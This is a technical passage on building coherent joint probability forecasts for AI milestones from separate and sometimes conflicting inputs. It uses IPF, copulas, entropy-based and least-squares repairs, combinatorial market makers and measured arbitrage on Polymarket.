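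With many conditionals the effect is large. Suppose forecasters give each of ten other milestones a probability of 0.75 if A happens, and an analyst fits these conditionals starting from a uniform seed. P(A) drops from 0.5 to 0.21, though no one has forecast whether A will happen. Describing a milestone's consequences in more detail therefore makes it look less likely.

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, defend the drop in one special case, when a person learns that A guarantees B. This rules out some of the ways A could be true, so A should become less probable. In the experts' seed, ruling out "only A" lowers P(A) from 0.5 to 0.375. That seems right for logical links. For instance, if someone points out that any system able to do an engineer's whole job would also pass the tests for general AI, then automating the job is harder than the experts had assumed.

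For conditionals below 1, Douven and Romeijn (2009) worry that all the distance rules proposed for the problem change Judy's probability for Red, and that each changes it by a different amount, with no principled ground for choosing among them. Eva and colleagues try to justify a choice by appealing to the accuracy of beliefs. They recommend the inverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is relative entropy with the old and new distributions exchanged. It splits into one part that involves only P(A) and another that involves only the conditionals, so a new value for P(B | A) leaves P(A) unchanged. *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization* (McCutcheon 2019) disputes their justification. Douven and Romeijn argue in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2009) that no distance is necessary, because Jeffrey's rule can handle the case. That rule assigns new probabilities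 to a set of exclusive cases and keeps the proportions within each.

The dispute matters much less once forecasters have also stated the marginals. With the experts' seed and marginals of 0.6 and 0.3, P(A and B) is 0.245 under the exchanged version and 0.256 under IPF. Replacing the experts' seed with a uniform one lowers the result much more, to 0.18.

### Asking for conditionals

The most direct source of dependence is a question such as "If A happens by the end of 2030, how likely is B by the end of 2030?" With two marginals, one answer completes the table. It also allows a check, because

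0.6 × P(B | A) + 0.4 × P(B | not A) = 0.3.

A forecaster who says 0.4 for the first conditional is committed to 0.15 for the second.

Such questions are easy to misread. "If A happens" should mean "if you learned that A had happened", but a forecaster may imagine someone making A happen, for instance through a government programme. Such a programme would be little evidence of general progress, so her answer would be too low. Her answer would be too high if she pictured A arriving in 2027, which leaves B three more years to follow, because the condition also covers A arriving in December 2030. Ten milestones also have 45 pairs, which is a lot to ask a volunteer about, and answers about pairs are little help in estimating whether three or more milestones will arrive together.

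### Chains of conditionals

Any joint probability can be written as a chain:

P(E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, apply this to AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimate the probability of each of ten necessary steps, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. They give 60% to inventing the algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour, 60% to cheap robots, and 46% to a massive expansion of chip and power production. The other five steps are avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delay caused by AI (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%). Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%.

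Multiplying conditional probabilities gives an exact result however the events depend on each other, so some critics were wrong to object that the events must be independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that their 46% for chips and power is far higher than the probability they would give without the earlier successes.

A better objection is that people rarely adjust their conditional probabilities enough. In the two-world model, where ten milestones each have a marginal probability of 0.6, the correct conditional probabilities are 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.88 and so on towards 0.90, because each success makes the fast world more likely. A forecaster who stays near 0.6 at every step gets a joint probability of 0.6%, when the correct answer is 17%. The essay's 30% risk of derailment by war drew this criticism. Much of that risk concerns Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's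 advanced chips, but a world that had already expanded chip production massively would depend less on Taiwan. Sanders acknowledged that the estimate may have relied too much on today's distribution of production. Another critic doubted that war should be a separate step, because it would delay AI without ruling it out, and the earlier steps already have a deadline.

Even a perfect chain of conditionals determines only part of a joint distribution. For ten events, the chain's ten conditionals give the probability that every step succeeds and the probability that each step is the first to fail, but not the probabilities of later steps after a failure. Specifying the full distribution would take 1,023 conditionals.

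### Copulas for arrival dates

Forecasts on Metaculus and in expert surveys are often distributions over dates, and a copula can join two of these directly. It is a function C that turns two marginal distributions into a joint one. Sklar's theorem of 1959 guarantees that some such function exists for any pair of variables:

P(first date ≤ s and second date ≤ t) = C(u, v),

where u is the probability that the first milestone arrives by s, and v the probability that the second arrives by t. For A and B, both by the end of 2030, the answer is C(0.6, 0.3).

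Bína and Jiroušek (2013), in *A Short Note on Multivariate Dependence Modeling*, use Frank copulas, a family with one parameter θ for the strength of the dependence:

C(u, v) = −(1/θ) × log[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)].

They let experts choose from five settings of θ. "Strong direct" is θ = 12, which gives a P(A and B) of 0.298, and "weak direct" is θ = 4, which gives 0.261. Independence is the limit as θ goes to 0 and gives 0.18. The two inverse settings are −4 and −12. The authors admit that an expert could hardly tell a θ of 3.5 from one of 4.4, but this makes little difference in the running example, where the two values give 0.254 and 0.265.

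The choice of family can do much more harm. Clayton copulas, which also have a single parameter, tie early dates together more closely than late ones. A Clayton copula with the same overall rank correlation as the Frank copula with θ = 4 gives 0.260 for A and B, so the two are nearly identical at this deadline. But if one milestone arrives within the earliest 5% of its distribution, the Frank copula gives the other a 17% chance of being equally early, while the Clayton copula gives it 58%. This case is the one that matters to people who worry about several milestones arriving in quick succession, and a forecaster who describes the dependence only as "weak but positive" has not specified which copula to use.

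With three or more milestones, the simplest extension of these copulas gives every pair the same dependence. To avoid this, Bína and Jiroušek choose a copula for each pair, divide each variable into about 20 intervals, and combine the resulting tables using IPF from a uniform seed. In one of their examples, the first two variables are independent, the first and third have θ = 4, and the second and third have θ = −4. IPF converges within three cycles. When they raise θ for the first and third variables to 12, no joint distribution fits, and IPF keeps repeating the same three tables. They advise against choosing the one with the highest entropy, because it would match the independent pair at the expense of the strongly dependent ones.

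### A shared hidden driver

Forecasters can also use the fast and slow worlds to build a joint forecast. They state the probability of each world, then the probability of every milestone within each. With two worlds, ten milestones require 21 numbers, and the resulting forecast is always coherent. Forecasters can easily add more worlds.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe whether a world is "fast", so two forecasters may mean different things by it. Replacing the label with something measurable, such as the computing power used in the largest training run of 2028, solves this but may leave out what really drives the milestones. Much also depends on how far apart the forecasters place the worlds. If A has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and B of 0.4 and 0.2, the marginals stay the same but P(A and B) falls from 0.24 to 0.20. And the method treats the milestones as independent within each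 world, which leaves out direct effects. Automated software engineering would presumably speed up work on general AI, even in a slow world. (Averaging experts who disagree about the pace of progress creates a similar correlation, which raises problems of its own.)

### Simulation models

A simulation uses equations to describe many drivers and how they affect each other. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model that draws random values for its parameters, computes a course of AI progress from them, and repeats this many times. Each run produces a date for every milestone, including the Automated Coder, which can do all the coding in an AI company, and superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The joint probability of any combination of outcomes is the share of runs in which it occurs, so the forecasts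 are necessarily coherent. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is a similar tool for Davidson's model that lets readers enter their own parameters.

In the AI Futures model, the earlier a "superhuman coder" arrives, the faster progress tends to be afterwards. In 17% of all runs, once AI has taken over AI research, each doubling of the research speed-up takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before, counting only improvements in the AI's judgement about which research to pursue. The share is 35% among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives two reasons. Some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after that milestone. The authors also specified a correlation between the parameters for coding ability and those for research judgement, so this part of the link is itself an expert judgement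 about the model's inputs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, isn't sure that the link has the right sign. He reasons that if the milestones come late, vast amounts of computing power will already exist, and progress might be extremely fast once AI can use it. The forecasts also depend heavily on the equations. Changes to the model, mainly to how it treats research automation, moved the group's median date for full coding automation back by three to five years, more than any new evidence had. A single set of equations leaves out this uncertainty, which affects all the milestones together, so it probably understates how strongly they depend on each other.

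The authors also adjust their own output. Eli Lifland's version puts the median date of the Automated Coder in late 2030, but he moves it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and data shortages. He also raises from 43% to 60% the chance that superintelligence follows within three years. These corrections apply to separate forecasts and don't specify how the joint distribution should change.

Relative entropy can fill that gap, with the simulation as the seed and the corrected forecasts as constraints. IPF then reweights runs instead of cells, so ten thousand runs need ten thousand weights however many milestones there are. The result preserves the model's dependence between milestones as far as the corrections allow, but a combination of milestones that never occurred in any run still has a probability of zero.

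## Repairing inputs that contradict each other

The methods described so far work only if at least one joint distribution satisfies all the constraints. Forecasts from different people often don't meet this condition, and the problem can be hard to notice because any two forecasts may look compatible even when the full set is not.

### IPF with contradictory inputs

Vomlel gives an example with three yes-or-no variables. They can stand for three milestones, X₁, X₂ and X₃, which share a deadline and have a probability of 0.5 each. Forecasters state that:

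- X₁ and X₂ turn out the same (both arrive or neither does) with probability 0.7
- X₂ and X₃ turn out the same with probability 0.7
- X₁ and X₃ turn out differently with probability 0.7

Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not. If X₁ and X₃ turn out differently, X₂ must differ from one of them, and the chance of that is at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The cells of the joint table show how large the conflict is. Either all three milestones turn out the same, or exactly one is the exception. X₁ and X₂ turn out the same if all three do or if X₃ is the exception, so the probabilities of those two cases must add up to 0.7. The other two forecasts give similar sums. Half the total of the three sums is 1.05, which is the combined probability of "all the same", "X₁ is the exception" and "X₃ is the exception". Since the probabilities of all four cases must add up to 1,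 "X₂ is the exception" would need a probability of −0.05.

From a uniform seed, IPF soon settles into a loop of three tables.

| IPF stops after matching | X₁ and X₂ same | X₂ and X₃ same | X₁ and X₃ different | All three arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.668 | 0.166 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.184 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.632 | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.150 |

The program's result always agrees exactly with the forecast it matched last, and agrees least with the one it matched longest ago. The chance that all three milestones arrive is 15% or 18%, depending on when the program stops. The probability that X₂ is the exception falls towards zero by about 46% per cycle, although no forecaster called that outcome impossible.

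Larger problems behave the same way. In *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, Du, Kurowicka and Cooke fitted a model of bacterial contamination in a chicken processing line to experts' estimates of six quantities, but the estimates were incompatible with the model. IPF always matched the sixth quantity exactly, because the program stopped after fitting it, and the errors were in the other five. Du and colleagues warn that in such cases IPF can also put most of the probability on a few scenarios.

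Before making repairs, an analyst should ask the forecasters what they meant. For instance, P(B | A) = 0.6 may conflict with the two marginals only because one group used a looser definition of general AI. Adding that definition to the table as a separate milestone then removes the conflict. The repairs below are for conflicts that remain after the analyst has asked, or for cases where the analyst can't reach the forecasters.

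### Projecting the stated probabilities

One repair changes the stated probabilities as little as possible until they are coherent. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi call this the coherent approximation principle. As Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, describe it, the analyst takes the stated probabilities q₁ to qₙ and finds the coherent p₁ to pₙ that minimise

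(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)².

In Vomlel's example, this lowers all three probabilities from 0.7 to 2/3. In the running example, the conditional implies P(A and B) = 0.36, which is more than P(B) = 0.3. The closest coherent values are 0.33 for both, and P(A) stays at 0.6.

The principle produces coherent probabilities for the stated events, but many joint distributions usually still fit them. Maximum entropy, or IPF from a chosen seed, then selects one of these distributions. In Vomlel's example, the repaired forecasts give probability 1/3 each to "all the same", "X₁ is the exception" and "X₃ is the exception". Each case consists of two cells, so maximum entropy gives each cell 1/6.

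With ten milestones, the calculation is a quadratic programme with 1,024 unknown cells, which an ordinary computer solves easily. With many more events, it becomes impractical. The general problem is NP-hard because testing whether probabilities are coherent includes testing whether a set of logical statements can all be true. No known algorithm is therefore fast in every case. Osherson and Vardi's program searched for a good solution by making random changes and took hours on a panel of moderate size.

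Predd and colleagues made the repair much faster by enforcing coherence only within small groups of events. A typical group contains "A and B", A and B. Their algorithm does the following:

1. Choose the groups, which may overlap.
2. Replace the probabilities in one group by the closest values that are coherent within the group.
3. Do the same for the next group, starting from the updated values, and keep cycling through the groups until the values settle.

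They tested it on five collections of forecasts about stocks, the economy, basketball and house prices. The largest came from 47 business students, who each judged 34 events built from 30 basic ones, which makes 1,598 forecasts. The algorithm took about 10 seconds on a desktop computer of the time and settled within ten cycles. (Whether such repairs make forecasts more accurate is a separate question.)

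The faster method can leave contradictions in place, because coherence within each group does not guarantee coherence overall. In Vomlel's example, the forecasts imply that X₁ and X₂ both arrive with probability 0.35, X₂ and X₃ with 0.35, and X₁ and X₃ with 0.15. Each figure is coherent with the two milestones' own probabilities of 0.5, so repairing the forecasts within the groups that Predd and colleagues used would not remove the contradiction. It would be detected by checking all three milestones as one group.

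Repairing groups in turn can also miss the closest solution. Suppose a milestone with a stated probability of 0.36 implies two others, with stated probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30. The closest coherent values are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33. If the algorithm repairs the first two milestones first, it moves both to 0.355. Repairing the first and third then gives 0.3275, 0.355 and 0.3275. This result is coherent but slightly further from the original forecasts, and it depends on the order of the repairs. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant of this procedure, converges to the closest solution.

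The repair of a conditional forecast depends on whether the analyst first converts it to a joint probability. If the analyst keeps P(B | A) = 0.6 instead of converting it to P(A and B) = 0.36, minimizing the sum of squared changes gives P(A) = 0.58, P(B) = 0.34 and P(B | A) = 0.58. The converted version gave 0.60, 0.33 and 0.55. The inputs contain the same information either way, but converting the conditional leaves P(A) unchanged and moves P(B | A) further from its stated value.

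### Minimising the misfit of the joint distribution

Vomlel's own repair, an algorithm called GEMA, works on the joint distribution directly. It looks for the joint distribution Q with the smallest value of

w₁ D(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + w₂ D(P₂ ‖ Q₂) + … + wₖ D(Pₖ ‖ Qₖ).

Here Pⱼ is a stated table for some of the milestones, Qⱼ is the table that Q gives for the same milestones, D is relative entropy, and the weights w sum to 1. If the inputs are coherent, the minimum is zero and Q matches them all. If they conflict, the weights determine how the misfit is divided among them.

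Each cycle of GEMA has two phases. In the first, it adjusts the current joint distribution to each stated table separately, as a single IPF step would, and averages the results. In Vomlel's example with a uniform seed, each adjustment gives one pair the required 0.7 and leaves the other two at 0.5, so each pair averages 0.567. The averaged tables all come from one joint distribution, so they can't contradict each other. In the second phase, GEMA returns to the joint distribution from the start of the cycle and runs one IPF cycle with the averaged tables as targets. Repeating both phases brings the three probabilities to 2/3, the same answer as projection.

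Vomlel includes the second phase, although the average is already a joint distribution, because IPF steps preserve the factorised form described earlier. If the algorithm starts from a uniform seed, its limit therefore has the highest entropy among all distributions with the same fitted tables. He proves that the misfit never increases from one cycle to the next, so its value converges, but he does not prove that it converges to the minimum.

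Du and colleagues study iterative PARFUM ("parameter fitting for uncertain models"), an algorithm that uses only the averaging phase. It also arrives at 2/3 in Vomlel's example. When the inputs are coherent, any distribution that PARFUM leaves unchanged satisfies all of them, but it may not be the one closest to the seed. With the experts' seed from the second section and the targets 0.6 and 0.3, PARFUM changes the odds ratio from 6 to about 6.6, which slightly alters the experts' view of the dependence. Du and colleagues therefore recommend IPF for coherent inputs and PARFUM for incoherent ones. In the chicken study, they thought PARFUM's fit degraded more gracefully than IPF's, but they did not measure this.

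*An Efficient Method for Probabilistic Knowledge Integration*, by Zhang, Peng and Wang, proposes SMOOTH, an algorithm that adjusts the forecasts along with the joint distribution. It runs ordinary IPF until the loop appears. Then, before each step, it replaces the stated table with a mixture of 99% of that table and 1% of the current fitted one. The stated tables slowly move towards each other until IPF can match them all. The fitted table's share must be small, because a large one would discard the original forecasts before they had influenced the result. Zhang, Peng and Wang checked convergence only by experiment, and SMOOTH does not weight sources by reliability.

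On Vomlel's example, starting from a uniform seed, GEMA needed 7.7 million fitting steps, SMOOTH about 4,000 and an accelerated version of SMOOTH 552. All three reached nearly the same misfit. GEMA is slow here because two cells have to reach zero, and under GEMA they shrink only in proportion to 1/k after k cycles. PARFUM reduces the same cells by about 10% per cycle. With a different set of contradictory tables, GEMA needed only 780 steps, so its running time is hard to predict.

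The seed can affect the result as well as the speed. Vomlel's experiments suggested that any seed of the right factorised form leads to the same answer. But when Zhang and colleagues used a different seed for the same forecasts, the final misfit was about 16 times higher with both GEMA and SMOOTH. A seed with zeros could have this effect, since neither method can make a zero cell positive.

### Squared distance and relative entropy

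Projection requires a measure of distance, and the choice can change the answer. Hess and Levine compare two that use relative entropy. For a fitted probability p and a stated probability q, the first is

f(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the other exchanges p and q. The table compares both with squared distance. Hess and Levine calculated the relative-entropy values in the last row.

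| Stated probabilities | Squared distance | f(p, q) | f(q, p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(B) = 0.30, P(A and B) = 0.36 | 0.33 for both | 0.329 for both | 0.33 for both |
| P(B) = 0.02, P(A and B) = 0.10 | 0.06 for both | 0.045 for both | 0.06 for both |
| 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99 for three events, exactly one of which happens | 0, 0.305, 0.695 | 0.01, 0.11, 0.89 | 0.04, 0.30, 0.66 |

The choice hardly matters when probabilities are moderate and conflicts are small. It matters near 0 and 1, because squared distance is the same for a change from 0.01 to 0.06 as for one from 0.50 to 0.55, although the first makes the event six times as likely. Extreme forecasts have the most influence under f(p, q). When several people judge the same event, f(p, q) averages their log-odds, whereas f(q, p) and squared distance average their probabilities. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 therefore combine to 0.27 under f(p,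 q) and 0.30 under the other two.

The version f(p, q) also cannot change a stated probability of exactly 0 or 1, because any change would carry an infinite penalty. If one person says a milestone is certain and another says it is impossible, this version has no solution. An analyst who uses it should first replace 0 and 1 with values such as 0.01 and 0.99.

Each distance suits a different assumption about where the errors come from. Predd and colleagues point out that squared distance gives the most likely coherent probabilities if each stated number is the true one plus random noise of the same size. Hess and Levine recommend f(p, q) for a single forecaster who wants to make her own beliefs coherent before they are scored with a logarithmic rule, and f(q, p) for combining independent sources of evidence. GEMA uses the same direction as f(q, p), but for whole tables. Separate forecasts of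 AI milestones most resemble the case of several sources, although the sources are rarely independent.

### What the weights mean

Weights determine how much each forecast changes when two contradict each other. If P(B) = 0.30 has three times the weight of P(A and B) = 0.36, least squares sets both to 0.315, rather than the 0.33 that equal weights would give.

Hess and Levine treat each forecast as the fraction of independent trials in which a source saw the event happen, and its weight as the number of trials. Minimising the weighted sum of f(q, p) then gives the coherent probabilities under which the reports are most likely. For example, a forecast of 0.30 with weight 100 counts as much as seeing the event 30 times in 100 trials. Vomlel also allows weights that express how credible a source is.

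Predd and colleagues average all the forecasts of the same event and weight that average by the number of forecasts. This follows from giving every individual forecast the same weight, but it can exaggerate the difference between popular and unpopular questions. If the weights were the Metaculus forecaster counts, about 1,800 for general AI and 332 for the gap question, the running example would give 0.309, close to the more popular forecast. But 1,800 people who read the same news are not 1,800 independent observations, so weights that grow more slowly than the number of people are easier to defend.

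Repeating a forecast can unintentionally give it more weight. A forecaster who says that P(B) is 0.3 and then adds that P(not B) is 0.7 has provided no new information, but least squares now counts her view of B twice and sets P(B) and P(A and B) to 0.32. Hess and Levine suggest methods that avoid this when each expert's own forecasts are coherent. These methods calculate every probability that follows from an expert's answers, measure the average misfit over a fixed selection of those probabilities, and give every expert the same total weight. The result then doesn't depend on which of several equivalent answers an expert gave.

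For conditional forecasts, the weights also determine which forecasts the repaired joint distribution fits well. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, argue that the best coherent joint distribution is undefined until someone assigns a weight to each conditional question. They tested this on conditional predictions by TabPFN-v2, a model for data in tables. Fitting the conditionals in one direction did not always improve the fit in the other, and the result varied between datasets. An analyst who fits only P(B | A) may therefore get a poor fit for P(A | B).

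### Outcomes that a repair rules out

In the running example, least squares gives P(B) and P(A and B) the same value, 0.33. The complete table is then 0.33 for "both", 0.27 for "only A", 0 for "only B" and 0.40 for "neither". The repaired forecast therefore assigns zero probability to general AI without automated software engineering. Nobody claimed that outcome was impossible, and the first section described how it could happen.

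The zero arises because the forecasts violated an inequality, P(B) ≥ P(A and B). The difference between its two sides is the probability of "only B". The stated numbers make this difference −0.06, and the smallest change that removes the contradiction raises it to exactly zero. Repairing a violated equation, such as P(B) + P(not B) = 1, need not produce a zero. If forecasters state 0.3 and 0.8, least squares changes them to 0.25 and 0.75.

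Hess and Levine's geometry shows that this happens in general. The coherent values of P(A), P(B) and P(A and B) form a tetrahedron whose corners are the four possible outcomes. On each face, the outcome at the opposite corner has probability zero. Forecasts that violate an inequality lie outside the tetrahedron. The closest coherent point is always on the surface, because any point inside could be moved closer to the forecasts, so at least one outcome gets a probability of zero. In Vomlel's example, the inequality is that the three stated probabilities can't add up to more than 2, and the repair gives zero probability to both cells in which X₂ differs from the other two variables.

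Switching to relative entropy does not solve the problem. Both versions keep an event above zero if a forecaster gave it a positive probability and logic allows it, as the last row of the table of distances shows, but they do not protect an outcome that nobody mentioned. In another of Hess and Levine's examples, the stated probabilities are 0.99 for the first milestone, 0.5 for the second, 0.1 for both, 0.4 for only the first and 0.4 for only the second. The last three leave 0.1 for "neither", but because of the 0.99, all three distances reduce "neither" to zero.

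If the repair wrongly gives B without A a probability of zero and that outcome occurs, the forecast gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The zero also makes P(A | B) = 1, so a planner who learns that general AI has arrived would conclude with certainty that software engineering is automated too. If the analyst later uses the repaired table as a seed, IPF will keep the zero.

### Tolerances and smoothing

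Another repair still maximizes entropy but no longer requires the fitted probabilities to match the stated ones exactly. The analyst sets a tolerance tₖ for each stated probability mₖ and chooses the highest-entropy joint distribution that puts each fitted probability within tₖ of mₖ. If the tolerances are wide enough, many joint distributions qualify, including some that give no outcome zero probability. The solution has the same product form as before, but a forecast whose fitted probability falls strictly inside its tolerance range has a factor of 1, so it has no influence on the result.

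In the running example, suppose P(A) must equal 0.6, while P(B) and P(A and B) may each differ from their forecasts of 0.30 and 0.36 by up to the same tolerance. If the tolerance is below 0.03, no joint distribution meets these constraints. The next table shows the result for some larger tolerances.

| Tolerance | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(only B) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | infinite |
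| 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The smallest tolerance that permits a solution gives "only B" a probability of zero, as least squares does. Wider tolerances make that probability positive, but they also allow maximum entropy to push the milestones towards independence, which is a poor default for AI (see the third section). At a tolerance of 0.10, little of the stated dependence is left. Because the probability of "only B" depends heavily on the tolerance, the analyst should report several values instead of one.

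Tolerances can also change undisputed forecasts. If P(A) has a tolerance of 0.05 like the others, it rises from 0.60 to 0.635, only because that makes the table more even. A small or zero tolerance for undisputed forecasts prevents this.

One way to set the tolerances is to treat each forecast as a measurement. Paaß (2013), in *MESA*, assumes that every stated probability comes from a sample, with larger samples for more reliable statements. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.046 for a probability of 0.30 and 0.048 for 0.36, which supports a tolerance of about 0.05. Paaß's own program uses the sample sizes differently. It first finds the distributions that fit the statements best, then picks the one with the highest entropy. Because fit has absolute priority over entropy, the program would still give "only B" a probability of zero.

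An analyst can instead balance fit against closeness to a seed that has no zeros, by minimising the sum of squared changes plus a constant times the relative entropy of the joint distribution to the seed. As a cell approaches zero, moving a little probability back into it reduces the relative entropy at an ever steeper rate, so the best solution has no zeros either. With a uniform seed, P(A) fixed at 0.6 and natural logarithms, a constant of 0.01 gives "only B" a probability of 0.001, and a constant of 0.05 gives it 0.045. The seed has to be part of the repair itself, because if the analyst first projects the forecasts to 0.33 and then runs IPF, "only B" must be zero for every seed.

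Asking forecasters about the threatened outcome is better than either method, because the answer adds information. If they give "B without A" a probability of 0.05, least squares produces 0.337 for P(B), 0.323 for P(A and B) and 0.013 for P(B without A). Sometimes their forecasts already imply the answer. Hess and Levine describe an expert whose forecasts imply a 10% chance of an outcome that she never mentions. When they combine only her stated numbers with those of a second expert, the outcome has a probability of zero. When they also include the probabilities implied by each expert's statements, its probability is between 13% and 19%, depending on the method. Including these implied probabilities requires knowing which forecasts came from the same person, which published medians don't show.

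## Market prices as inputs

With the repairs in the last section, the analyst must find the contradictions and decide which numbers to change. Traders on an exchange have a financial reason to do both, because they can place de Finetti's bets with real money. If they could trade related contracts together at no cost, the prices should be coherent before the analyst sees them.

### A pair of nested contracts

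Suppose an exchange lists contracts on milestones B (general AI by the end of 2030) and C (an AI system that equals or surpasses the best humans at every task by then). Each contract has a YES share, which pays €1 if the milestone happens, and a NO share, which pays €1 if it doesn't. C implies B, but YES costs €0.30 for B and €0.34 for C. A NO share on C then costs €0.66, so a trader can buy YES on B and NO on C for €0.96 in total.

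| By the end of 2030 | YES on B pays | NO on C pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | €0 | €1 | €1 |
| B happens without C | €1 | €1 | €2 |
| Both happen | €1 | €0 | €1 |

She gains at least €0.04 whatever happens. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes the general strategy of buying YES on the wider contract and NO on the narrower one.

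Her purchases raise the price of B and lower the price of C. The price of the more heavily traded contract moves less, much as a forecast with a larger weight does in a least-squares repair. Trading then continues past the least-squares solution, which sets both prices to €0.32 and so gives "B without C" a probability of zero. At those prices the pair costs exactly €1, can't lose money, and pays €2 if B happens without C. Traders who think that outcome possible will keep buying the pair until the two prices differ by roughly the outcome's probability.

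### One market maker for every combination

On an ordinary exchange, every trade needs someone to take the other side. With many possible combinations of milestones and few traders, a person who knows something about one combination may find nobody to trade with. To solve this, Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a single automated market maker that holds a probability for every cell of the joint table and always offers to trade.

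Anyone may replace the current table with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives the score of her table minus the score of the table she replaced. Hanson favours the logarithmic scoring rule, under which she receives

b × log(new probability / old probability)

for the cell that occurs, or pays if the result is negative. The constant b determines how much money it takes to move the prices. Because each trader in effect pays off the one before, the sponsor of the market pays only for the difference between the first table and the last, however many people trade.

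This is the same as buying and selling shares. Under the logarithmic rule, the price of a cell is proportional to exp(s/b), where s is the number of shares sold so far that pay out in that cell, plus a constant for its starting price. If a trader buys q shares that pay €1 if A happens, s rises by q in every cell inside A and stays the same elsewhere. Dividing by the new total Z makes the prices add up to 1 again, so the trade multiplies

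- every cell inside A by exp(q/b)/Z
- every cell outside A by 1/Z,

with Z = P(A) × exp(q/b) + 1 − P(A). Since all cells inside A share one factor, that factor must equal the new P(A) divided by the old one. Likewise, the factor outside A must equal the new P(not A) divided by the old one. These are the factors of an IPF step, so a trade that moves P(A) to some value is exactly one IPF step with that value as its target.

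Suppose the sponsor starts the market from the experts' seed in the second section (0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40) with b = €100. A trader who believes that P(A) is 0.6 buys 40.5 shares on A for €22.31. This multiplies "both" and "only A" by 1.2 and the other two cells by 0.8, as the first step of IPF did. She gains €18.23 if A happens and loses €22.31 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain €2.01, which is b times the relative entropy of the new table to the old one. If a second trader then moves P(B) to 0.3, and the two keep returning P(A) and P(B) to their own estimates in turn, the market follows the cycles of IPF until P(A and B) reaches 0.256. The sponsor's opening prices determine the dependence between A and B until someone trades on a combination.

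A bet on B given A wins or loses money only if A happens. Hanson (2007) proves in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that under the logarithmic rule such a bet leaves P(A) unchanged, and that no other scoring rule has this property once there are three or more outcomes. A market using the logarithmic rule therefore avoids the Judy Benjamin problem. If a trader moves P(B | A) from 0.6 to 0.4 in the experts' table, P(A) stays at 0.50, whereas minimising relative entropy with the same conditional as a constraint lowered it to 0.48.

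Covering all combinations costs the sponsor no more than covering each milestone separately. If she believes her opening table, her expected loss is at most b times the table's entropy, which is €128 here. Two separate market makers for A and B with the same b could cost her €137. Computation is the harder limit, because updating the prices is NP-hard in general. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a market that used a factorised joint distribution to keep the computation manageable. It ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims on foreign events at a time and about 300 users a month.

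### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large exchange that settles trades on a blockchain, has no market maker of this kind. Traders post offers to each other separately for each contract, so coherence depends on arbitrage, in which people look for contradictory prices and trade on them. Two studies measured how much arbitrage takes place.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) examined 17,218 yes-or-no contracts that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Some belong to questions with several possible answers, such as who will win an election. Each answer has its own contract and exactly one pays out, so the YES prices should add up to $1. For 662 of 1,578 such questions, the sum was at some point far enough from $1 to offer a worthwhile profit.

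Links between separate questions were harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues asked a language model which combinations of answers could occur together. Of 46,360 pairs of questions about the November 2024 US election, the model classified 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them.

They estimate that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage:

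- $10.6 million from YES and NO shares of the same contract
- $29 million from the different answers to one question
- about $95,000 from linked questions.

The last figure is the most relevant to AI milestones, which exchanges usually list as separate questions, but it covers only some of the ways questions can be linked. The study compared only questions with the same end date, and it counted two questions as linked only if a set of answers to one was equivalent to a set of answers to the other. Contracts on general AI by 2028 and by 2030 would fail both tests, although a yes on the first implies a yes on the second.

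Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, use stricter criteria and find far less arbitrage profit. They count a profit only if a trader bought a complete set of answers within ten minutes, or bought shares and used Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds. They find $291,424 for the year the earlier study covers, about 1% of the $29 million. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each account's trades over a window they put at about an hour and allowed unlikely answers to be missing from the set. A trader who buys YES at $0.40 and, after some news, NO at $0.50 locks in a profit even if the prices were coherent throughout. The $40 million therefore probably overstates how incoherent the prices were, while the stricter criteria miss anyone who assembled a set slowly.

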